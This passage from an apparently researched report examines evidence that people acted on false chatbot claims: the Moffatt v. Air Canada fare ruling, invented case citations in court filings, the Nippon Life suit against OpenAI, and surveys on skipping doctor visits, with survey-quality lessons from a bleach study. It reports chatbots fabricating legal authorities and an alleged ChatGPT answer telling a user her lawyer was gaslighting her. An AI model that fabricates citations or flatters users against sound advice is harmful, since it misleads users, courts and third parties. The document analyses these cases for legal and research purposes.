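Two of these, the duty of care and the negligence, concern the airline's conduct and don't explain why Moffatt booked. The other three match the links from a false claim to a real loss, except that they also require the reliance to be reasonable. If a person acts on a claim that hardly anyone else would have believed, the claim still caused the action, but a court could refuse compensation.

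### A screenshot, two bookings and a refund form

Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, so nobody had to reconstruct its wording from memory. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative also admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words". It was equally clear that Moffatt bought the outward ticket on 11 November and the return ticket on 16 November.

The best evidence that Moffatt believed the chatbot is the refund application, dated 17 November. People rarely apply for a refund unless they expect one, and Moffatt applied long before there was a legal case to prepare for. Researchers who read transcripts could likewise look for later actions that make little sense unless the user believed the false claim. A traveller who turns up at the gate without a visa, for example, probably believes she doesn't need one.

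The application is weaker evidence of why Moffatt flew, because someone who would have gone to Toronto at any price might also have asked for money back. But Rivers accepted Moffatt's own statement that they wouldn't have flown at the last minute if they had known they would have to pay full fare. He found it consistent with Moffatt's conduct, which included looking into bereavement fares beforehand and pursuing the refund for months afterwards.

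Air Canada objected that the correct rule was on another page of its website. The chatbot's reply linked to that page, so Moffatt could have found the mistake with one click. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He therefore found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable. He also rejected, as "a remarkable submission", the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

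### What the flights would otherwise have cost

To calculate damages, Rivers had to work out the position Moffatt would have been in without the false statement. The amount depends heavily on what one assumes about that counterfactual position.

| What Moffatt would otherwise have done | Cost of the flights | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Applied before travelling and received the reduced fares | $969.48 | $670.88 |
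| Stayed in Vancouver | $0 | $1,640.36, less whatever the journey was worth |
| Flown anyway at the full fare | $1,640.36 | $0 |

Rivers awarded $650.88, which corresponds to the first row except for a $20 difference caused by two $10 errors in his arithmetic. With interest and tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02.

The reduced fare was partly an assumption. Moffatt reported that an Air Canada employee had quoted about $380 for each flight over the telephone. The airline was in the best position to know the real figure but provided no evidence of it. Rivers drew an *adverse inference*, which means he assumed the missing evidence wouldn't have helped the airline. He used $380 and added taxes and airport charges. Researchers can't normally draw this inference, because a company may withhold its records to protect its users' privacy.

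Rivers didn't explain why the first row is the right one. Rivers accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have paid the full fare at short notice, which rules out the third row but neither of the others. The award makes sense if Moffatt, on learning the real rule, would have applied for the reduced fare before leaving. That is plausible because Moffatt was already asking about it, although there was only a day between the death and the flight. The return journey is slightly different, because by 16 November Moffatt was presumably in Toronto and needed to get home. Moffatt also applied for the refund a day before the return flight, so that half of the request may have been in time even under the airline's real rule, a possibility Rivers didn't discuss.

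The choice of comparison matters even more for the office worker who resigned after a chatbot told him his bicycle shop was certain to succeed. Under the rule in *Moffatt*, a court would compare his position with the one he would have been in without the chatbot's claim, in which he might still have his salary. If the court instead compared it with the position he would have been in had the claim been true, it would award him the profits of a successful shop.

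The decision has limited authority. Hedley described it as "low-level" and the problem as "only rather superficially analyzed" in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for specialists in the law of obligations. Barry Sookman, a lawyer, regards it in his commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) as an incremental step from earlier law on companies' responsibility for automated tools. Air Canada didn't explain how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so the answer may have been prepared text. The airline was also selling the tickets that its chatbot described. If a general-purpose chatbot gives a traveller a wrong answer about another country's visa rules, the company behind it isn't selling her what the chatbot described, and she might find it harder to establish a duty of care.

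### Citations to cases that don't exist

Moffatt needed a screenshot to connect the chatbot's words with the booking, but a court filing that cites an invented case both contains the false claim and is the user's action based on it. Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and a chatbot helping with this may make up a decision with a plausible name and page number. If the user files the text, the court keeps a dated copy, and anyone can check whether the case exists. The invented place name "Sacred Canyon of Humantay" pointed to a chatbot in much the same way.

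Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about legal filings that contain AI hallucinations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Charlotin recorded 462 for the first quarter of the year, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by that date. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and doesn't consider invented citations a major problem. The latest figures may still rise, since a quarter's cases can take time to find.

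Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, has stricter entry rules than the collections of harm reports. It normally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions for decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. The database is incomplete and its coverage is uneven. In June 2026, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) counted 1,116 American cases among its 1,600, but Charlotin said that American court records are easier to search.

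The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's personal injury suit against an airline. The passenger's two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply to the airline's motion to dismiss, and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. After the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these decisions, the passenger's lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also produced. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his explanation that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

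Even in this case, the false claims don't explain everything that followed. The lawyers had to answer the airline's request anyway, so ChatGPT's inventions affected only the contents of their filing. The $5,000 penalty also reflected the lawyers' own conduct. According to Charlotin's summary, Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, and punished them for failing to check their work and for defending the invented cases afterwards.

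An invented citation also doesn't prove that the filer believed the case was real. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's draft without reading it closely may have no opinion on any particular citation, only a general belief that the draft is good enough. When a court says that a party "relied on" an invented case, it may mean only that the party cited the case to support an argument. Reliance as defined here also requires that the filer believed something the chatbot claimed.

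Sometimes even the chatbot's involvement is only inferred. In *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions*, an appeal court in Western Australia found that a man representing himself had cited fictitious authorities, but it wrote only that he might have had help, "perhaps" from a program such as ChatGPT. In England, a senior Crown prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*, a blog post by guestposter (2026), quotes a Guardian report that two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer in an internet search. People who use search engines this way may act on a chatbot's claim without thinking they have consulted one.

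False claims about real cases are harder to trace to a chatbot than invented cases are. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants complained in January 2026 that a brief contained fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The next day the other side's lawyer admitted using AI without checking the citations and filed a correction. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the decisions. A reader who saw only the corrected brief could easily mistake those errors for a lawyer's own misreading. If chatbots invent fewer cases but keep misdescribing real ones, the number of cases recorded in a database like Charlotin's could fall faster than the number of people who act on false legal claims.

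Much of the harm from these filings falls on people who never used the chatbot. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* cites a ruling by Linda Kevins, a New York judge, that such filings waste the opposing party's and the court's time and money. In a case now before a federal court in Chicago, an opposing party is trying to recover such costs from the chatbot's maker.

### Nippon Life and the settled claim

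The insurer Nippon Life (2026) sued OpenAI in March, alleging that ChatGPT helped Graciela Dela Torre reopen a dispute she had already settled. The suit seeks $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, when Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, described the arguments over OpenAI's request to dismiss it.

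Dela Torre sued Nippon Life for ending her disability benefits and settled in January 2024. She later told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement, and on 7 January 2025 he replied that she couldn't. Nippon Life alleges that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was "gaslighting" her, and that ChatGPT answered that he was. She then dismissed her lawyers and, with ChatGPT's help, asked the court to reopen the case.

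| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT told Dela Torre that her lawyer was gaslighting her | Allegation |
| She dismissed her lawyers because of this | Allegation |
| She asked the court to reopen the case on 22 January 2025, representing herself | Court record |
| ChatGPT drafted her filings | Allegation, supported by an invented citation |
| The settlement was valid, and she couldn't reopen the case | Court order of 13 February 2025 |
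| OpenAI is liable for Nippon Life's costs | Undecided on 9 October 2026 |

The evidence that ChatGPT contributed to the filings is fairly good. In April 2025 Dela Torre cited a decision called *Carr v. Gateway*, but the volume and page number she gave lead to unrelated cases. When Nippon Life's lawyers asked ChatGPT about *Carr v. Gateway*, it gave the same year and wrong reference. This is a stronger test than the doctors' general question to ChatGPT in the bromide case, because two sources are unlikely to invent the same page number independently. However, a chatbot that could search the web might have found Dela Torre's filing. Nippon Life also points to the tone of her documents and to small symbols in the headings, such as the scales of justice. These are weaker evidence, since people can pick up a chatbot's style or share a template.

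None of this proves that the "gaslighting" answer made her dismiss her lawyer. By Nippon Life's own account, she wrote on 3 January, before the alleged exchange with ChatGPT, that she wanted to challenge the settlement. Her lawyer's refusal gave her another reason to part with him. Without ChatGPT, she might still have hired someone else or written a motion herself. ChatGPT more plausibly affected the number of filings. Nippon Life lists 44 motions and similar documents in her second lawsuit alone, and one person would struggle to produce that many without help.

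In the lawsuit, Nippon Life also gives two explanations of her conduct that are hard to reconcile. To prove that OpenAI interfered with the settlement, it must show that OpenAI intentionally induced her to break it and thereby caused the breach. To prove abuse of the courts, it must show that the filings had an improper motive, so it describes her as driven by "sustained animosity" and says her attempts to undo the settlement reflect "not a legal misunderstanding" but anger. The angrier she was to begin with, the more likely she would have pursued Nippon Life without a chatbot's encouragement. Her anger and the encouragement may both have contributed, but a court would need evidence of how much the encouragement added.

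OpenAI argues that users who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions are responsible for doing so, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). It also contends that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and doesn't practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). OpenAI further argues that ChatGPT can't have the knowledge and intent that the alleged wrongs require. Nippon Life answers that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that OpenAI is responsible for its tool. Kalish sees some tension in OpenAI's position, because the company also praises ChatGPT as a helpful tool that "advances access to justice".

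A court could accept OpenAI's argument about intent and dismiss the suit without considering why Dela Torre acted. A company can therefore win even if its chatbot's claim led the user to act, so anyone who uses court decisions as evidence has to read the reasons as well as the result.

### Getting hold of the conversation

Nippon Life's lawyers had to question ChatGPT themselves to show that it probably wrote the filings. The original conversations would be better evidence, and courts, unlike researchers, can order people and companies to hand over documents. According to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026), a federal court in New York has ruled that conversations with chatbots aren't covered by privilege, the rule that lets people keep their discussions with a lawyer secret. An opponent may therefore be able to obtain a user's chats, including any that contradict the user's story.

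Companies may also have to produce records, but they resist. OpenAI (2025) formally objected to orders to produce ChatGPT conversation logs in a group of copyright cases. In March 2026 a judge in the same litigation ordered it to produce 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The newspapers and authors in those cases want to know whether ChatGPT reproduced their work, so what users did afterwards hardly matters. A dispute over reliance would require far fewer logs, but they would have to include the user's messages as well as the chatbot's replies. Logs that a user has deleted or a company withholds make reliance harder to establish, in court as in research.

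### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires member states to make manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, even if they weren't careless. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text, which the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* summarises, gave the date as 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May 2026. The previous directive still applies to older products. It may be hard to tell which directive covers a chatbot, because companies update chatbots constantly and a substantial enough update counts as a new product.

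The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, but they exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. A printed guidebook with a wrong visa rule would therefore fall outside the directive. A chatbot that generates the same mistake is harder to classify. The user could argue that the software is defective because it produces false answers, while the company could argue that the answer is only information.

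A claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the company must disclose relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets and other people's interests. If it fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective, which is similar to the adverse inference in *Moffatt*. The company can also request evidence from the claimant, which could include other conversations or messages from friends who gave the same advice.

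Once a claimant has shown that a product is defective, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. The court must also presume a causal link if the claimant shows that the link is likely but faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The company can rebut either presumption.

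These rules suit a machine that injures someone directly better than a chatbot that gives advice. The recitals of the European Union's directive mention cases in which a claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Moffatt didn't have to do that, because the screenshot showed what the chatbot had claimed. It was harder to establish whether Moffatt would otherwise have flown, because that depended on a person's plans. A court might still find this excessively difficult to prove, since the directive mentions complexity only as a particular example. But the company could try to rebut the presumption with evidence that the person had already decided.

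This directive also does not cover many of the losses in chatbot cases. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised damage to psychological health), damage to property and the destruction of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. *Pure economic loss*, meaning money lost without any such damage, does not by itself create liability.

| Loss after a chatbot's false claim | Covered kind of damage? |
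|---|---|
| Poisoning by a chemical the chatbot recommended | Yes |
| Wages lost during treatment for that poisoning | Yes, as a result of the injury |
| Medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| A fare lost because the traveller had no visa | No |
| Wages lost because the user resigned to open a shop | No |
| An insurer's legal fees | No |

A "yes" means only that the damage is of a kind the directive covers. The claimant would still have to establish the defect and the causal link, with the help of the presumptions if they apply. The distinction between the two kinds of lost wages matters when counting reported actions. "I quit my job" could describe a larger loss than a week in hospital, but the person who resigned would have to sue under other national law that the directive leaves in place, such as contract or negligence law.

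Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a California lawsuit over the kind of damage the directive would cover. The plaintiff, a Florida pastor, alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Hospital records could prove the embolism, but like the invented woman with chest pain, he would also need evidence that he would have gone to a doctor sooner without the advice.

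### Warnings, checking and the user's own choice

The companies have reasonable arguments. They can't verify every answer a chatbot gives, but a user who is about to spend money or go to court can often check a claim in a few minutes, and the companies warn users to do so. If a chatbot displays a warning that it can make mistakes and links to the official visa page, a traveller who ignores both has been careless, and it may seem unfair to make the company pay for her whole holiday.

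*Moffatt* doesn't settle how much a disclaimer protects a company. Air Canada argued that the terms of its *tariff*, the contract with its passengers, protected it from liability. Rivers held that the airline hadn't proved this because it didn't give the tribunal the relevant part of the tariff. Another airline with a clearly worded contract might succeed with this defence. Rivers also found that customers needn't check one part of a company's website against another, but someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about an airline's fares has more reason to check the airline's own website.

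Courts expect more checking from people who file documents. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites an amendment to American court rules that requires people to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". It also cites research that found specialised legal tools gave false answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time, so paying for a professional product doesn't remove the need to check. Checking is ordinary work for a lawyer, but it is harder for people who represent themselves, who often can't afford a lawyer to check the draft. According to Hicks, they make up most of Charlotin's cases.

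If Dela Torre were suing OpenAI, her own choices would give it a strong defence. Her lawyer had already given her the correct answer and she allegedly preferred ChatGPT's, so a court might well find her reliance unreasonable. But Nippon Life is the claimant, and its interference claim depends on whether OpenAI induced her to break the settlement, not on whether it was reasonable for her to rely on ChatGPT. Nippon Life also says she had no ban on tailored legal advice to ignore when she filed her motion to reopen the case, because OpenAI only added one to its terms months later, on 29 October 2025.

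Under the European Union's directive, a company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, and the directive's recitals say that a warning isn't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault also caused the damage. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the compensation. If a man poisoned himself after both a chatbot and a friend recommended bromide, the chatbot company would remain liable for the full amount, provided he had proved the rest of his case. If he had also ignored a clear warning on the packet, a court could reduce his compensation even if it accepted that the chatbot's answer was one of the causes.

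## Surveys that ask people whether they acted on AI information

The Human Line Project's reports come from people who chose to write in, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. Pollsters can estimate one by questioning a cross-section of the public, and they can also ask about things people didn't do, such as seeing a doctor, which hardly ever come up in a chat. Several organisations in the United States, Britain and Canada ran such surveys in 2025 and 2026. Most asked whether people had acted on what a chatbot told them, but few asked whether the information was false.

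### Skipped visits to the doctor

The most carefully worded question comes from the polling company Gallup and West Health, a group of American non-profits that works on the cost of health care. Their *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* asks whether, at any time in the past 30 days, the respondent did not see a healthcare provider "you otherwise would have seen" because of information or advice from AI. The quoted words limit the question to visits that would have happened without the AI, so someone who never meant to see a doctor should answer no.

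Gallup surveyed 5,660 adults from its randomly recruited panel between October and December 2025. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report that 14 per cent of those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days answered yes.

This figure could include both the invented woman with chest pain and a man with a cold who reads, correctly, that it will pass within a week and cancels his appointment. Respondents weren't asked whether the information was true. Eleven per cent of recent users also said that AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe. People seldom follow advice that they recognise as unsafe, so this group may overlap little with the people in the earlier figure.

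Respondents may also misjudge what they would otherwise have done. Raynes and Maese found that 14 per cent of recent users had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, and 16 per cent because they couldn't get access to a provider. These users may blame the chatbot for a missed visit that they couldn't have made anyway. Only 4 per cent of recent users strongly trusted the information, so at least ten of the 14 percentage points must come from people who stayed away without strongly trusting what they had read.

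West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), a press release about the survey, says that 84 per cent of recent users "still saw a healthcare provider". That appears to be the share who answered no when asked whether they had skipped a visit, which would include people who weren't ill. The press release also projects that 14 million adults skipped a visit. However, West Health estimates that 66 million adults have ever used AI for health advice, and 14 per cent of that is only about 9 million, so the 14 per cent figure is safer to quote than the projection.

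In Britain, King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) put a similar question to 866 people who had used a chatbot for health advice. Twenty-one per cent said they had at some time decided against seeking professional advice because of something a chatbot told them. Gallup's figure covers only one month, so the two aren't directly comparable. The King's researchers accept that some of these people had conditions too minor to need a doctor. Seventy-six per cent of the 866 also said a chatbot had encouraged them to seek professional help. If some of them went to a doctor only because of that, chatbots may have caused some visits as well as prevented others.

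KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults about AI and health in February and March. Of those who had used AI for advice on their physical health in the past year, 58 per cent said they later saw a doctor or other provider. The rest may have stayed away because of a false answer, a correct one, the cost, or a quick recovery. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), conducted in June, 29 per cent of American chatbot users said they used chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor, but this figure does not show what they decided.

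### Decisions about money

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, commissioned a survey of 5,026 people with bank accounts in April 2026, of whom 630 had used AI when choosing a financial product in the past year. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* reports that the share of these users who followed the AI's suggestion ranged from 14 per cent for vehicle insurance to 25 per cent for credit cards. Between 62 and 80 per cent compared the advice with other information.

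People could choose more than one answer, and the answers overlap. Someone who checked a suggestion elsewhere and then took it might tick both boxes or only the one for checking. Only 58 per cent of the 630 had asked AI to suggest what they should do, so some of the others may have had no suggestion to follow. The question doesn't cover whether the advice was wrong or how it harmed them.

The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a later survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them. In it, 38 per cent believed it was fine to base an investment decision solely on AI's output. This result is easier to misread because it is an opinion, which is weaker evidence than even a planned action.

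### Asking whether the advice was wrong

One survey question does cover both an error and its consequences. Uswitch, a price-comparison website with an interest in publicity, published the results in *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026). The polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 British adults for it in July and asked the 837 who had turned to AI for advice whether a chatbot had ever given them advice that "turned out to be wrong and caused a real problem". The five million in the title would correspond to about 180 of the 2,000 respondents, or roughly a fifth of the 837.

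The wording excludes advice that was merely dull or unhelpful. But respondents have to judge for themselves what was wrong, and an investment that failed through bad luck can later seem like the result of bad advice. The office worker whose bicycle shop failed could answer yes even if the chatbot had given him a realistic estimate of his chances. The question also doesn't specify that the respondent followed the advice, although most people would probably assume this.

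| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share | Did the question ask whether the information was false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Health-Gallup | US adults who had used AI for health in the past 30 days | Not seeing a provider because of AI | 14% | No |
| King's College London | 866 UK users of chatbots for health advice | Ever deciding against professional advice because of a chatbot | 21% | No |
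| KFF | 407 US users of AI for physical health | Later seeing a doctor or other provider | 58% | No |
| FCA | 630 UK users of AI for financial products | Following the AI's suggestion | 14–25%, by product | No |
| Uswitch | 837 UK users of AI for advice | Wrong advice that caused a real problem | About a fifth | Yes, in the respondent's opinion |

A better questionnaire would split the last question into parts: what the chatbot claimed, what the person did before learning it was false, how they learned that, and what harm they suffered. The answers would still only be reported actions, and a well-known survey from 2020 shows how misleading those can be.

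### Bleach against COVID-19

In May 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, surveyed Americans online about how they were protecting themselves from COVID-19. Four per cent, equivalent to about ten million American adults, said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach in the previous month. The figures for soapy water and for household cleaner were also 4 per cent.

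Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, repeated the survey that June and July with the same wording and the same supplier of respondents. They questioned 600 people and then another 688, and again about 4 per cent reported each of the three practices. This time they also added questions to catch people who weren't answering properly.

Some of these questions tested attention, for instance by asking which of four words was most closely related to another. Others had only one believable answer. In the first sample, 5.8 per cent of respondents said they had suffered a fatal heart attack, 11.9 per cent claimed to know the meaning of "wuttlet", an invented word, and 12.2 per cent said they could name from memory every senator who had ever served. The second sample had a question about eating concrete for its iron content.

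In the second sample, Litman and colleagues also asked people who reported swallowing or gargling a cleaning product whether they had meant to answer yes, whether they had done it on purpose, and how. Very few of the reports remained after these checks.

| Stage, in the second sample of 688 | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Reported drinking or gargling at least one of the three products | 55 |
| Passed the attention and "impossible" questions | 12 |
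| Confirmed that they had meant to say yes | 3 |
| Confirmed that they had done it on purpose | 1 |
| Gave a believable account | 0 |

The last respondent claimed to be 20 years old, have four children and weigh 1,900 pounds, and described the cleaning method as "YXgyvuguhih". One person who reported soapy water was remembering a childhood punishment for swearing, so not everyone was joking or careless.

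The study has some weaknesses. It counted anyone in the second sample who didn't confirm a yes as a "problematic" respondent, so the finding that no other respondent swallowed cleaner is partly true by definition. A person who fails an attention question might still have drunk bleach. Several of the researchers work for CloudResearch, which has its own tool for screening survey respondents. The samples were small. If none of 461 careful people report something, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.65 per cent (3 ÷ 461, a standard approximation for the upper 95 per cent limit), or more than a million adults.

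But other records make it very unlikely that ten million people drank bleach. American poison centres received 28,158 calls about disinfectants in the first three months of 2020, compared with 25,021 in the same months of 2019, and half of the calls concerned children under five. Litman and colleagues accept that some people may have drunk bleach, but claim that they were too few for a national survey to detect.

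### Why rare actions attract false answers

A small number of careless people can produce most of the yes answers to a question about something rare. Suppose 1,000 people take a survey. Fifty of them answer at random, and half of those, 25 people, say yes. The other 950 answer carefully, and 1 per cent of them, about 10 people, really did what the question asks about.

The careful respondents supply 9.5 yes answers on average and the random ones supply 25. Of the 34.5 in total, 25 are false, which is about 72 per cent. The survey would show a rate of about 3.5 per cent, more than three times the true one. In general, if a share *r* of the sample answers at random, half of them say yes, and a share *p* of careful respondents did it:

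false share of yes answers = 0.5*r* / (0.5*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*)

| True rate among careful respondents | Rate the survey shows | False share of yes answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.6% | 96% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 72% |
| 10% | 12.0% | 21% |
| 40% | 40.5% | 6% |

Errors in surveys about rare events mostly inflate the count, because almost all respondents have not experienced the event and can only err by answering yes. Some careless respondents also favour yes over no, and a few people give outrageous answers because they find them funny. Litman and colleagues describe an American study in which 253 adolescents reported having used an artificial limb for more than a year. Interviewers who met them in person could confirm only two.

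The figures on skipped doctor's visits are more reliable than the bleach figures because they are larger. If 5 per cent of Gallup's respondents had answered at random, they would account for 2.5 of the 14 percentage points. The King's figure is less reliable because it comes from an online panel, and Litman and colleagues classed 23 and 33 per cent of their own online samples as problematic. If a quarter of the King's respondents had answered at random, the rate among the careful ones would be about 11 per cent instead of 21. This assumption is pessimistic, because someone who fails one check doesn't necessarily answer everything at random.

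A survey that asked people whether they had resigned because of a chatbot would be much closer to the bleach case. If one careful user in a thousand had resigned for that reason and 5 per cent of answers were random, nearly all the reported resignations would be false.

### A fivefold risk in Canada

Careless answers can also make two unrelated things look linked. This matters for a widely reported survey by the Canadian Medical Association, which represents the country's doctors. The polling company Abacus Data surveyed 5,001 Canadians for the association, according to CP24's *Doctors warn against dangers of health misinformation from AI sources* (2026). Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Using AI for self-care often leads to harm* (2026) reports that people who had acted on AI's health advice were five times as likely to come to harm as people who hadn't.

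Suppose 950 people answer such a survey carefully. Of these, 350 have followed AI advice and 600 haven't, and 4 per cent of each group (14 and 24 people) have had a bad experience with their health, so the advice makes no difference. Now add 50 people who answer yes to every question. The first group grows to 400 people with 64 reports of harm, or 16 per cent, while the second stays at 4 per cent. People who followed AI advice now appear four times as likely to come to harm.

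Litman and colleagues saw this pattern in their own data. In their first sample, risky cleaning practices explained 27.2 per cent of the variation in health symptoms among problematic respondents, but only 3.5 per cent among other respondents.

The Canadian result may still be right. But even if every respondent answered carefully, sick people have more reason to ask AI for advice and are also more likely to get worse anyway. Harm after following advice also doesn't mean that the advice was false, since sound treatments have side effects. Ritchie (2026), a reporter for the Canadian Press, notes that the survey can't have a margin of error because its online respondents weren't a random sample.

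The result has also changed in the retelling. In CP24's *False online health information prompts doctors to intervene, survey finds* (April 2026), the association's president, Margot Burnell, spoke of a fivefold risk of "reporting self-harm" among people who follow advice from "online sources". She was apparently referring to the same survey and probably meant self-reported harm rather than deliberate self-injury.

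That article is about a survey of 645 doctors, 97 per cent of whom had intervened after a patient followed false or misleading information from the internet, including from AI. Doctors are better placed than patients to recognise that a claim was false. But each doctor sees many patients, so the figure is a poor guide to how many patients follow such information. If one patient in 300 did and each doctor saw 1,000 patients, about 96 per cent of doctors would see at least one such patient.

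### Checks that help

Litman and colleagues recommend several checks that catch different mistakes. Attention questions identify people who aren't reading. Impossible items, such as the fatal heart attack, identify people who say yes to everything. Asking "did you really mean that?" catches slips, and in the second bleach sample it removed nine of the 12 people who had passed the earlier checks.

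Asking for details is useful because true reports tend to be easy to elaborate. Respondents who had used alcohol sprays described the bottle and what they did with their clothes, although some turned out to have sprayed their clothes and not themselves. If someone reports resigning from a job, a pollster could ask when their last day was and what the chatbot had told them beforehand. Litman and colleagues also suggest video interviews with a few respondents. A few confirmed cases would at least prove that the behaviour exists.

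Pollsters can test their questions before the survey starts. The DRCF, a forum of British regulators, set out to measure harm from errors in AI tools, and its *Understanding consumer use of generative AI* describes cognitive interviews on the draft questionnaire. In such interviews, a few people explain how they understand each question. Pollsters might learn, for instance, that some people count a wrong restaurant recommendation as "a real problem".

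KFF removed people from its survey only if they failed at least two checks, while Litman and colleagues removed anyone who failed one. This looser rule may be part of the reason KFF removed only one case, though its mostly randomly recruited respondents may also have been far more careful than those in the bleach surveys.

### Harm that people can't report

Surveys also miss cases, because people can't report harm from a false claim they still believe. The man who avoids salt because of a chatbot's bad advice will call it good advice until a doctor corrects him. In KFF's survey, 92 per cent of people who had used AI for their physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers. Some of them may have been misled without knowing it. The high approval ratings for distorted conversations with Claude also suggest that this happens.

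People may find it easier to see others as victims of misleading information than themselves. In a British poll about health information from all sources, 17 per cent of adults said that misleading information had affected them personally. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *Can you spot health misinformation?* describes a gap between how seriously people take the problem in society and how exposed they think they are. Their confidence may be justified, but people who had been misled without realising it would also feel confident.

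The two kinds of error can offset each other. Suppose that 50 of the 950 careful respondents lost money because of a false answer, but only half of them have found out, so 25 answer yes and 25 answer no. The 50 people who answer at random supply another 25 yes answers. The total of 50 matches the number of careful respondents who lost money, even though half of the yes answers are false. Attention checks would remove the false answers and leave a count of 25, which is half the true number.

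### From a questionnaire to a chat

An unprompted chat message such as "I quit my job" is in one respect better evidence than an unchecked survey answer, because it can't result from a leading question or a box ticked at random. But chat users may write things that aren't true because they are testing the chatbot, playing a character, joking, or venting after a bad day at work. Someone who is tired of the chatbot's objections may also present a plan as already done.

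Real resignations are rare, so even a small number of these false statements could outnumber them. Suppose a chatbot wrongly assures someone that a business will succeed in each of 100,000 conversations. If 20 users really resign and mention it, and one user in 2,000 falsely claims to have resigned, there will be 50 false statements, and about 71 per cent of the reported resignations will be false. These numbers are invented, and the real share of false statements could be much lower. Sharma and colleagues' instructions exclude role-play and fiction, which should remove the obvious cases but not false claims that read like sincere ones.

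Surveys offer some indirect evidence on how open people are with chatbots. In the King's College London survey, 25 per cent of people who used chatbots for health advice said that wanting to discuss their concerns anonymously was one of their top three reasons. Pew Research Center found that 35 per cent of American chatbot users turn to chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. These people have a reason to be truthful, because a false description of a symptom would get them a useless answer. But 77 per cent of adults in KFF's survey were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, which may lead some users to change or leave out details. Openness about health also doesn't show how often people tell chatbots the truth about other things, such as having left a job.

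Some of the survey checks also work on transcripts. A user who says he quit his job and mentions, unprompted, a notice period, his manager's reaction and a final payslip is more believable than one who reports it in a single sentence. Such details are less convincing if the user might be writing fiction, because people enjoy inventing them. Implausible claims elsewhere in the conversation are a poor reason to dismiss a report, although in a survey an answer such as a weight of 1,900 pounds suggests that the other answers are worthless. A user who believes that the police are watching him through the television may really have moved house because of that belief.

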